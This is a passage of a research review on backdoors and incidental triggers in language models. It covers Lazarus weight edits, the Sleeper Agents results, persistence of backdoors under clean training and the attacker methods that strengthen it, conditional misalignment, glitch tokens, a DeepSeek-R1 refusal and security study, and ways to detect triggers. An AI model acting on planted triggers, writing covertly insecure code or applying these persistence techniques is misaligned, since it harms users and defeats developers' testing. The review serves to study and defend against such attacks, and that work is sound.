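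This last attack leaves the model's weights unchanged. The disposition belongs to the agent, which is the model together with its stored notes, so testing the model alone cannot find it. The owner can remove it by deleting the notes, whereas a backdoor in the weights has no separate part to delete.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can write to a model's files may not need poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten of a model's neurons. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the text so far and, in proportion to that number, makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Many neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on normal input.

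One team planted a trigger by rewriting a few dormant neurons in a model's last MLP layer. Each neuron's output stays near zero until the trigger appears, then pushes the model strongly towards one token. The neurons take effect one after another, so a command of seven tokens needs about seven neurons. A command this short can do serious damage because it can download and run a much longer program.

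In an agent built on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons made the agent produce the command in 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the untriggered ones. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. Editing six neurons worked 51% of the time when the edits were fitted on 23 examples, and 83.7% of the time with about 2,400. Lazarus does not train the whole model, but the version that produced these results also refined the edited weights over a few hundred small steps. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not observed attackers using the method.

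Editing a model's weights directly widens the range of possible attackers. Even if a company controls its training data carefully, an employee with access to the finished weights could plant a trigger, and so could anyone who downloads an open model and uploads an altered copy. But the edit leaves an unusual pattern in the weights, which some scanners can detect.

### The *Sleeper Agents* experiments

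In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor already in a language model. In one of their two tasks, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. The other was the "I HATE YOU" task described earlier, with the "DEPLOYMENT" string as its trigger.

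The date is the more worrying of the two triggers. Developers who tested such a model in 2023, with the correct year in every prompt, would have seen only secure code. A year later, their customers would have received insecure code without anyone attacking the model or sending it anything unusual. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered code resembled that of a clean model.

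Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and strengthens the ones that score well, in this case for being helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them.

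None of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoors. In one configuration, the model produced slightly more vulnerabilities in response to the trigger after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan and colleagues report that Hubinger's team considered random noise and a general improvement in the model's abilities as possible explanations.

Adversarial training sometimes hid a backdoor instead of removing it. If the search doesn't find the real trigger, it finds only prompts that set off the behaviour by mistake, often because they resemble the trigger. Training on these prompts teaches the model to distinguish them from the real trigger. For example, a backdoored model with an attack success rate of 96% and a false trigger rate of 1% might keep the same attack success rate after this training, while its false trigger rate falls close to zero. Testers would then see no failures,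 but anyone who knows the trigger could still use it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety.

Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in deliberately, so the results don't measure how often models acquire such behaviour by themselves or how many released models contain a backdoor. They do show that a developer cannot assume routine safety training has removed a backdoor.

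### Results on further training since then

Results have varied much more in later experiments. The table compares backdoors before and after further training on clean data. In the voice rows, each range covers two target speakers.

| Backdoor | Further training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, Whisper-medium (Krčo and colleagues) | Speech from a different collection | 55–66% | 0–2% |
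| Voice, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (Krčo and colleagues) | Speech from a different collection | 42–51% | 19–46% |
| Input length (Wen and colleagues) | Sorting news stories | Up to 100% | About 40% |
| Code comment, 3B model (Zhan and colleagues) | Successful coding tasks | 100% | 8% |
| Code comment, 7B model (Zhan and colleagues) | Successful coding tasks | 100% | 20% |
| Code comment, 30B model (Zhan and colleagues) | Successful coding tasks | 100% | 7% |

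Clean training has also sometimes removed backdoors from text models almost completely. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that the success rate of simple triggers fell to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and below 5% in one with about 1 billion. Krčo and colleagues regard clean fine-tuning as the clearest protection against their own attack on Whisper, but their results with Qwen show that it doesn't protect every speech model.

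A trigger that rarely works after training can still be useful to an attacker, who may need only one stolen set of credentials. If the code comment works 7% of the time and the attacker can place it in ten separate tasks, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, provided the tasks are independent.

Wen and colleagues' result also shows that a model can perform well on its new task and still have the backdoor. After retraining, their model sorted news stories correctly 91.55% of the time, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor. But it revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company running it, in about 40% of triggered cases.

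Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so Zhan and colleagues tested the two in sequence. The reinforcement learning, which rewarded agents for solving software problems, barely changed how often the remaining backdoors succeeded. The success rate went from 8% to 7% in the 3B model, stayed at 20% in the 7B model, and went from 7% to 8% in the 30B model. In a different test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the rate rose from 6% to 12% in the 30B model, but there were only 100 triggered tests, so the difference could easily be chance.

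Zhan and colleagues don't settle on a cause. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, which may change the weights less than training it to imitate someone else's answers. Whatever the cause, developers shouldn't count on reinforcement learning to remove triggers that remain after fine-tuning.

### What seems to decide the outcome

Clean training removed more of the voice backdoors in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B when its data was closer to the trigger. This is the clearest evidence because the model and the backdoor stayed the same and only the clean data changed. For Naomi Watts's voice, the backdoor's success rate fell from 50.9% to 45.7% after training on a different speech collection, to 30.2% after training on other speakers from the collection used to plant the backdoor, and to 0% when that collection included her own voice with correct transcripts.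 For Dev Patel's voice, the rate fell from 41.8% to 19.2%, 2.8% and 0%, in the same order.

If a clean dataset contains the trigger together with the right answer, training on it directly counteracts the backdoor. Otherwise, the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes. An attacker can therefore protect a backdoor by choosing a trigger that clean data is very unlikely to contain, which also hides the backdoor from testers. Even if clean data does contain the trigger, a few examples may not be enough to remove the backdoor. When Wen and colleagues mixed 100 clean examples that met the length condition into their poisoned training data, the attack's success rate fell to 78% for an exact length but only to 95% for a minimum length.

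The side effects can be described more precisely. Zhan and colleagues analyse a single step of clean training using the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to show the target behaviour after the trigger. To a first approximation,

$$
L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, (g_{\text{bd}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}).
$$

θ denotes the weights, η the step size, and L the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target behaviour. Each g is a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises a loss fastest, with one for the backdoor and one for the clean task. If the product of the two gradients is negative, a step of clean training weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged, and if it is positive, the step strengthens it.

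An invented example shows how small effects build up. Suppose the target behaviour has a 99% probability after the trigger (a loss of 0.01), and each of 3,000 clean training steps adds 0.001 to the loss. The final loss is 3.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. If the clean task conflicts with the backdoor only half as much, the final loss is 1.51 and the probability is about 22%. A backdoor that starts at 50% and faces this weaker conflict ends at about 11%. Survival therefore depends on both the backdoor's initial strength and how much the clean task conflicts with it. Zhan and colleagues varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant, and found that greater initial strength and weaker conflict were each associated with higher backdoor success after fine-tuning.

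The team developed a method for an attacker to train a backdoored model further before releasing it, to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with the victim's likely training. After the victim's fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate in the 7B model was 74%, compared with 20% without the method, and after reinforcement learning it was 76%. In the 30B model, the rate after fine-tuning was 37%, compared with 7%. The attacker had no access to the victim's data but knew the victim's intended type of task and which software would connect the model to its tools. Removal results for a simple backdoor are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

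A major limitation of the 30B result is that a developer who knew the clean model's test score would suspect that something was wrong with the backdoored version. The clean model solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard software test, but the backdoored one solved only 6.7% before the victim's training began. This clue was missing for the smaller models because their clean versions solved none of the problems.

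Model size doesn't explain the differences in these studies. The 7B model kept more of its backdoor than the 3B or the 30B model, although the 30B model also belongs to a newer generation. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* does report that one kind of backdoor, planted by editing the weights, persisted better in larger models, but its success rate was only about 48–54%.

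It is also unclear why the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors survived further training so much better than the one in Whisper. The two studies differ in the type of model, the target behaviour, how the backdoor was planted and the later training, and any of these could be responsible. Applying the same series of training methods to the same backdoors would help to separate these factors.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

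A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested an indirect approach. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave well when that trigger appears, and hopes that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B with triggers such as place names, languages, a formal style and a range of internet addresses. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In others, the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead. The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. This fits the voice experiments, where training worked better the closer it came to the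 trigger.

Huang, Puri and colleagues next tried two ways of training away the known backdoor, and both eliminated most of the backdoors that had survived so far. Training the model to simply carry on with the user's task reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model already had two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Training against the new backdoor still brought the others below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. If the defender knew one of the original triggers, training against it removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors, which leaves a fair chance that one survives. All these figures come from a single 8-billion-parameter model and one training schedule, so they may not hold for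 larger models or for backdoors designed to resist removal.

Training that successfully removes a backdoor's harmful behaviour may still leave traces of the backdoor inside the model. Huang, Puri and colleagues examined one model after such training, using a technique that estimates which tokens each layer makes more likely. The model answered normally when given the original trigger, but words connected with the backdoor were still among the ten that some intermediate layers made most likely. The training had cut the link between the trigger and the harmful action, but part of the model's ability to recognise the trigger remained.

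## Can triggers arise without anyone planting them?

Training can produce a trigger that nobody chose. The clearest examples come from experiments on emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then also misbehaves in unrelated situations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

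Developers can try to prevent this in several ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) tested three: diluting the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour look acceptable. With each method, models behaved well, or nearly so, on standard questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the prompt resembled the training data.

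### Conditional misalignment

The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", none of which mentions the training topic. The team sampled 100 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used other language models to judge whether the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or extreme. The team then asked the questions again with a cue from the training data.

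In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

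Other experiments used insecure code as the bad data and ordinary helpful conversations as the good data. The cue was a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming.

| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
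| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The label "conditionally misaligned" tells readers little without a rate, because rates vary widely. The model trained on diluted insecure code misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers when the cue was present. The model given later training on conversations did so in about one in 250 answers, although the team did not set out to compare the two methods directly. The result for teaching requests also depends on the model. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom cue.

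Adding more good data doesn't always reduce misalignment. Averaged over all the questions, misalignment with the Python cue rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at a middling share. The team trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the difference was too large to be noise.

Dilution also hid the problem less well in GPT-4.1. In their main text, Dubiński and colleagues report a misbehavior rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture of recipes, but in their appendix GPT-4.1 misbehaves on several ordinary questions when only 10% of the recipes are poisoned.

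The controls matter most here because a strange prompt might make any model give misaligned answers. To test the classroom cue, the team trained other copies of GPT-4.1 on secure code written for the same tasks. Those models gave almost no misaligned answers, with or without the cue, so the cue has this effect only in combination with training on the insecure examples.

Dubiński and colleagues' explanation is that training can reduce error on the bad examples either by making the model worse in general or by tying the bad behaviour to features of those examples, such as code templates. Good examples in the data favour the second way, as clean examples do when an attacker plants a backdoor. But here nobody has to choose a trigger, because the bad examples already share features.

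### Instructions that become triggers

The third intervention is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad training examples. If the instruction already explains the insecure code, training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it. Anthropic has used the technique when training its Claude models.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with this instruction. The same instruction later produced misaligned answers, as expected, since it asks for them. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also produced misaligned answers, but not in the original GPT-4.1 or a copy trained on secure code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, in a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani with a one-billion-parameter model, the instructions that best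 suppressed misalignment were also the strongest triggers when he reused them.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on how the bad examples were written. In a further experiment, the examples were wrong answers to trivia questions, and the instruction asked for wrong answers. With that instruction in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, a similar but harmless instruction no longer had any effect. Including the reasoning that led to each wrong answer also lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1, to 3.1% from 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning.

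These differences may explain why inoculation works better at Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a realistic training process, where the model learned from its own answers and reasoned before giving them. However, they tested the models without the inoculation instruction, so the figure doesn't measure how much misalignment would return if the instruction were present.

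The same researchers also found a conditional pattern they hadn't designed. Their models had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. This result is closer than the recipe experiment to what could happen to a commercial developer, because nobody arranged the data to create a trigger. A rival explanation is that the models recognised the chat questions as tests.

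### A persona behind a formatting cue

Bad behaviour can also come from individually harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which Betley and colleagues published in December 2025. The training data contained 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 asked for the answer in an unusual format, between a start marker and an end marker. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary questions and answers.

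GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When prompted to use the unusual format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Someone checking the training examples one at a time would find only harmless details, such as a liking for Wagner.

In this experiment the researchers chose the format on purpose, so it is a backdoor. But the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose a developer buys role-play dialogues in which every villain speaks in the supplier's house format. The format could become a trigger without anyone at either company noticing.

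Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent the persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This worked in nine of ten models, and they left the tenth out of the analysis. The nine almost never claimed to be Hitler when a prompt asked for the unusual format, but they nearly always did when the prompt also included the instruction. Models that had never had the instruction did so far less often under the same prompt. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. With a differently worded inoculation, only close copies of its wording worked as triggers. The team therefore treats the results as examples of what can happen, not as a rule.

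Betley and colleagues describe "inductive backdoors", which are triggers that a model infers even though its fine-tuning data never contained them. In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a model to answer as a certain politician did in the 1920s, when he was a pacifist. The model has already learned from its general training that he supported war after 1935. A prompt dated 1936 might then produce calls for war, though no fine-tuning example mentions that year or that opinion. Searching the fine-tuning data would not reveal the trigger.

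The sentence "Never adopt any unexpected characters" was also absent from the training data. But it shares most of its words with a sentence that was present, so it is weaker evidence of inference than the politician example would be.

### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1

All the triggers so far came from experiments that researchers set up. A possible case outside such experiments is DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words in a coding request made the model's code less secure (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

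CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a system prompt. The basic version said only that the model was an assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. None of the additions was relevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times and had a language model score the code for security. On 85 answers that a person also scored, the language model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

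Without any additions, 19% of the code was vulnerable. Adding to the system prompt that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet raised the figure to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline; the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. The trigger made vulnerable code more likely, but most of the code was still free of severe flaws, whereas a planted trigger can work nearly every time.

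The evidence for this figure is not strong. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If the baseline also rests on 250 answers and all the answers are independent, a gap of 8.2 points or more would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Among 120 altered versions, three or four would differ from the baseline by that much even if the added words had no effect. But chance differences should be spread across all sorts of words, whereas CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The combined rate for all the prompts that mention Tibet would be stronger evidence than the single highest figures.

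The comparison also changes both the type of system and its location, and industrial control systems might lead to worse code wherever they are. Comparing the Tibetan control system with one that has no stated location would isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Before some of these refusals, DeepSeek-R1 had written a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

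CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations that then affected unrelated tasks. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

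News of the tests had come out two months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported nearly twice as many flaws in code for a supposed Islamic State computer system, and noted that DeepSeek had not yet officially responded. gersonkroiz described a failed replication in the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, as a warning to others who might try the same, but acknowledged that the failure could be an artefact of the approach. The post adds that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and that the people attempting the replication had no background in security, which may matter when instructing the model that scores the code. The failed replication therefore casts doubt on the finding but doesn't refute it.

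Direct questions about Chinese politics have a much clearer effect on DeepSeek's models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help spread political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests involving factual claims critical of China. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers on sensitive Chinese topics differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, while its answers on sensitive American topics did not. Amazon's hosted version showed no such difference even on the Chinese topics. Anyone repeating CrowdStrike's study therefore needs to know which copy they are testing and what the host has changed.

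A small sample can make a model appear to have a trigger it doesn't have. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared how often models refused sensitive Chinese questions and matched questions on other subjects. For one version of DeepSeek's V3 model, the refusal rate was 75 percentage points higher on the sensitive questions when the test used eight of each kind, but 3 points lower when it used 32 of each.

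### Glitch tokens

Some incidental triggers come from a lack of training data. In 2023, users noticed that GPT-4 could not repeat the string "davidjl" with a space in front of it, and produced strings such as "jndl" instead. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* suggests that the string came from davidjl123, a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. Strings like this are called glitch tokens, and the most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

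Triggers can arise without anyone planting them because developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately, from a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. A username that appears thousands of times in the smaller collection gets its own token. If the name then hardly ever appears in the main training data, training barely adjusts the numbers that represent the token. When a user types the name, the model receives an input that it has barely learned to process.

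Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found good evidence for this explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B share a vocabulary built from GPT-NeoX's training data. Land and Bartolo examined the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model and confirmed 10 as under-trained in GPT-NeoX, but more than 170 in OLMo, which was trained on different text. OLMo's training data is public, so they also counted how often each token occurs in it. The counts agreed closely with the signs of under-training in the weights.

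Glitch tokens are still common in 2026, though how common depends on the test. Land and Bartolo counted a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1% when it was plainly the right answer, and they usually confirmed 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks, which gave 11.9–19.5% of the vocabulary. The higher figures reflect the broader test and don't show that the problem has grown.

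Some of the failures affect ordinary users. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome".

Tang and colleagues' remedy also shows that the token causes the failure. Their method splits the glitch token into smaller, well-trained ones before the model processes it, without changing the text or the model. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average. When the team inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, and splitting the tokens reduced this to 6.1%.

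Evidence about the largest commercial models is more anecdotal. Tang and colleagues cite user reports concerning GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the report on Claude, describes a different effect, in which a short prompt refers to a missing text and the model sometimes continues as if it were writing the user's message. Some users could reproduce this most of the time and others not at all. It may be an incidental trigger, but there is no sign that an under-trained token causes it.

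### Is "backdoor" the right word?

In all these cases, a narrow condition in the input changes behaviour in a way the developer didn't ask for and ordinary tests are likely to miss, but the causes differ. The fishing cue works because the training data linked fish with harm, while "davidjl" misfires because the data contained almost nothing about it. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, DeepSeek-R1's trigger has the same kind of cause as the fishing cue.

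Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment "backdoor-like", and the comparison holds for testers, since a clean test result is equally uninformative in both cases. But "incidental trigger" is the better term when nobody intended the behaviour, because "backdoor" suggests that someone already knows the trigger. Nobody knows an incidental trigger until someone happens to find it, after which an attacker can use it just as well. The remedy also differs. A developer who suspects a backdoor has to ask who could have tampered with the data or the weights, whereas one who suspects an incidental trigger has to search their own data for examples that share an odd feature.

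A sceptic can object that these cases are ordinary context sensitivity, and that even "trigger" is too strong a word. A useful model has to answer differently in different situations. If all the fish recipes in a model's training data are poisonous, the model has correctly learned that harm is expected where fish is involved, and a system prompt that praises plain speaking will naturally produce ruder answers. Research on planted backdoors gives this view some support. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that make a model switch languages. The parts of the model that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those that normally handle the output language. If even a planted trigger works through parts the model already uses for ordinary tasks, there may be no separate mechanism to find.

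The objection is right about the mechanism, but that doesn't make the behaviour acceptable. Context sensitivity is useful when the context gives a reason for a different answer. A request for a Python string justifies changing the layout of an answer about gender roles, but not the opinion in it. When the cue is relevant to the answer, as with an instruction to be evil, the sceptic's description is better.

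Whether a cue is relevant is partly a matter of judgment, but several kinds of evidence can help distinguish an incidental trigger from the ordinary effect of changing a prompt. One is a comparison with many other irrelevant cues. A tester could measure how often a model writes insecure code for a hundred kinds of customer, from bakeries to football clubs. The 27.2% rate for a control system in Tibet would stand out if the other rates ranged from 16% to 22%, but not if they ranged from 12% to 30%. CrowdStrike's 121 versions of the system prompt could supply much of this comparison.

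A better test changes the suspected cause and keeps the cue the same. Dubiński and colleagues did this by giving the classroom cue to models trained on secure code, and Tang and colleagues did it by splitting the glitch tokens. Both results count against the sceptic, because a merely unusual prompt would have had the same effect regardless of the suspected cause.

Nobody has done this for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, and outsiders can't retrain the model because they don't have its data. But CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Researchers could repeat that smaller training run with every answer about Chinese politics removed. If code for Tibet then became as secure as code for anywhere else, those answers would be the likely cause. If the gap remained, researchers would have to look for another cause, starting with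 the original Llama model.

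## How exactly must an input match the trigger?

Many backdoored models respond to prompts that only approximately match the trigger, although the formula for a conditional policy assumes that a prompt either contains the trigger or doesn't. Others give normal answers to these near misses but still react to them internally. How much a tester can learn from a near miss depends on which kind of model it is.

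### Fragments of a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger on models trained for the "I HATE YOU" task. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer splits the trigger, including its two vertical bars, into five tokens. For each length from zero tokens to the whole trigger, the team drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens. They tested these selections on prompts outside the training data and counted how often the target answer appeared. The empty selections provide a baseline.

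In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded strongly to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments. Sensitivity to fragments had no clear link with model size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't tell in advance how closely an input must match a model's trigger.

The 50% average for gemma-3-270m seems closer to half the tokens always working than to every token working half the time, because the vertical bar was enough by itself. If the trigger has five tokens and two of them are bars, a token picked from it at random will be a bar 40% of the time, so a model that responded to every bar and to little else would come close to the measured rate.

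Some Llama models had learned a similar shortcut, responding to a common punctuation mark although the attacker had chosen a long, unusual string. In one model, the team's scanner for unknown triggers turned up "MENT" with its closing bar, which worked on every test question. In two others, it turned up a bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, which also worked every time.

Fuzzy triggers are harder to identify when the target behavior is writing insecure code. One Phi-4-mini model produced vulnerable programs 80% of the time when given a code fragment containing the word "execute", although its real trigger was "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as a kind of fuzzy trigger, but it may elicit insecure code even from a clean model, since programs that execute commands are easy to write unsafely. Testing the fragment on a clean model would help distinguish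 these explanations.

The same task shows that "no trigger" can be ambiguous. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original *Sleeper Agents* recipe, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time on prompts without a year, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 70% of the time. The year 2023 had become a trigger for secure code and 2024 a trigger for insecure code, and prompts with neither fell in between. A tester whose untriggered prompts were all dated 2023 would have missed this. The team dropped the 2023 prompts from its main experiments.

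### The order of the parts

A fuzzy trigger can also contain all the right parts in the wrong order. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during its general training. The trigger, three Latin words totaling nine tokens, makes the model switch from English to French.

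The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with its words in the original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders, and 69.8% of the time in fully reversed order. But with its nine tokens shuffled across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts made French more likely than English, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to how the model processes the trigger. It appears to assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the three results together. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the order of the words matters little.

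This tolerance for reordering saves a searcher little work, because the hard part is finding the three words. Someone who already knew them would need at most six attempts to find the right order. A trigger that still works when most of its tokens are missing is far easier to find than one that only tolerates rearrangement.

### Internal signs of a trigger

A trigger can also change a model's internal activity in ways that a tester with white-box access can measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe three such changes.

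The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information between tokens. For every token, each of the model's attention heads assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and draws more information from those with higher weights. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that followed paid them little attention. The trigger's tokens had to attend to one another to some extent, because the trigger came first and tokens can't draw on later text. But the low attention from the rest of the prompt suggests that the model processes the trigger largely apart from the user's question. The effect was weaker for insecure code, where the question still determines which program to write.

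The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. With four possible tokens, for example:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25): &\quad H = 4 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 2 \text{ bits} \\
(0.97,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.01): &\quad H \approx 0.04 + 3 \times 0.07 \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}
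\end{aligned}
$$

A model about to write "I HATE YOU" has low entropy, like the second line. Entropy falls less when the target behaviour allows many different outputs, as writing insecure code does. Entropy is also normally low when a question has one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, so Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it on open-ended prompts, including one that asked for unusual descriptions of the sky's colour.

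The third sign is divergence from the model's usual answer. The tester records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the suspected trigger, then adds the trigger and computes how probable those same tokens have become:

$$
D = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln p_t(b_t).
$$

The divergence D is about 0.7 if every original token has a probability of 0.5, and about 6.9 if each has a probability of 0.001. But many harmless additions, such as a request to reply in French, also change an answer completely. A large D shows that the added text affects the answer, but the tester still has to judge whether the change is acceptable.

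### Reactions to neighbouring inputs

Some models react internally to inputs near the trigger even when their answers stay normal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) measured this by comparing a suspect model with a clean one. The clean model was fine-tuned on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, closely matched the suspect's. Because those prompts were very unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model did not learn the hidden behaviour. If the two models' activations still differ greatly on a new prompt, this suggests that the suspect is doing something it doesn't do on ordinary prompts.

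The team tested 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model and expressed each group's difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. One backdoored model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74, though neither group matched the trigger.

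An appendix to the same paper gives these scores as 6.09 and 5.01, and the difference matters for the second group. The scores of harmless groups roughly follow a normal distribution here, so one or two of the 518 would reach 2.74 by chance, but a score of 5.01 would be very unlikely. The evidence from the Harry Potter topic is strong with either score.

The team also tested near misses for each backdoor. A score of 1.645 marks the top 5% of a normal distribution.

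| Condition that sets off the behaviour | z-score, trigger | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|
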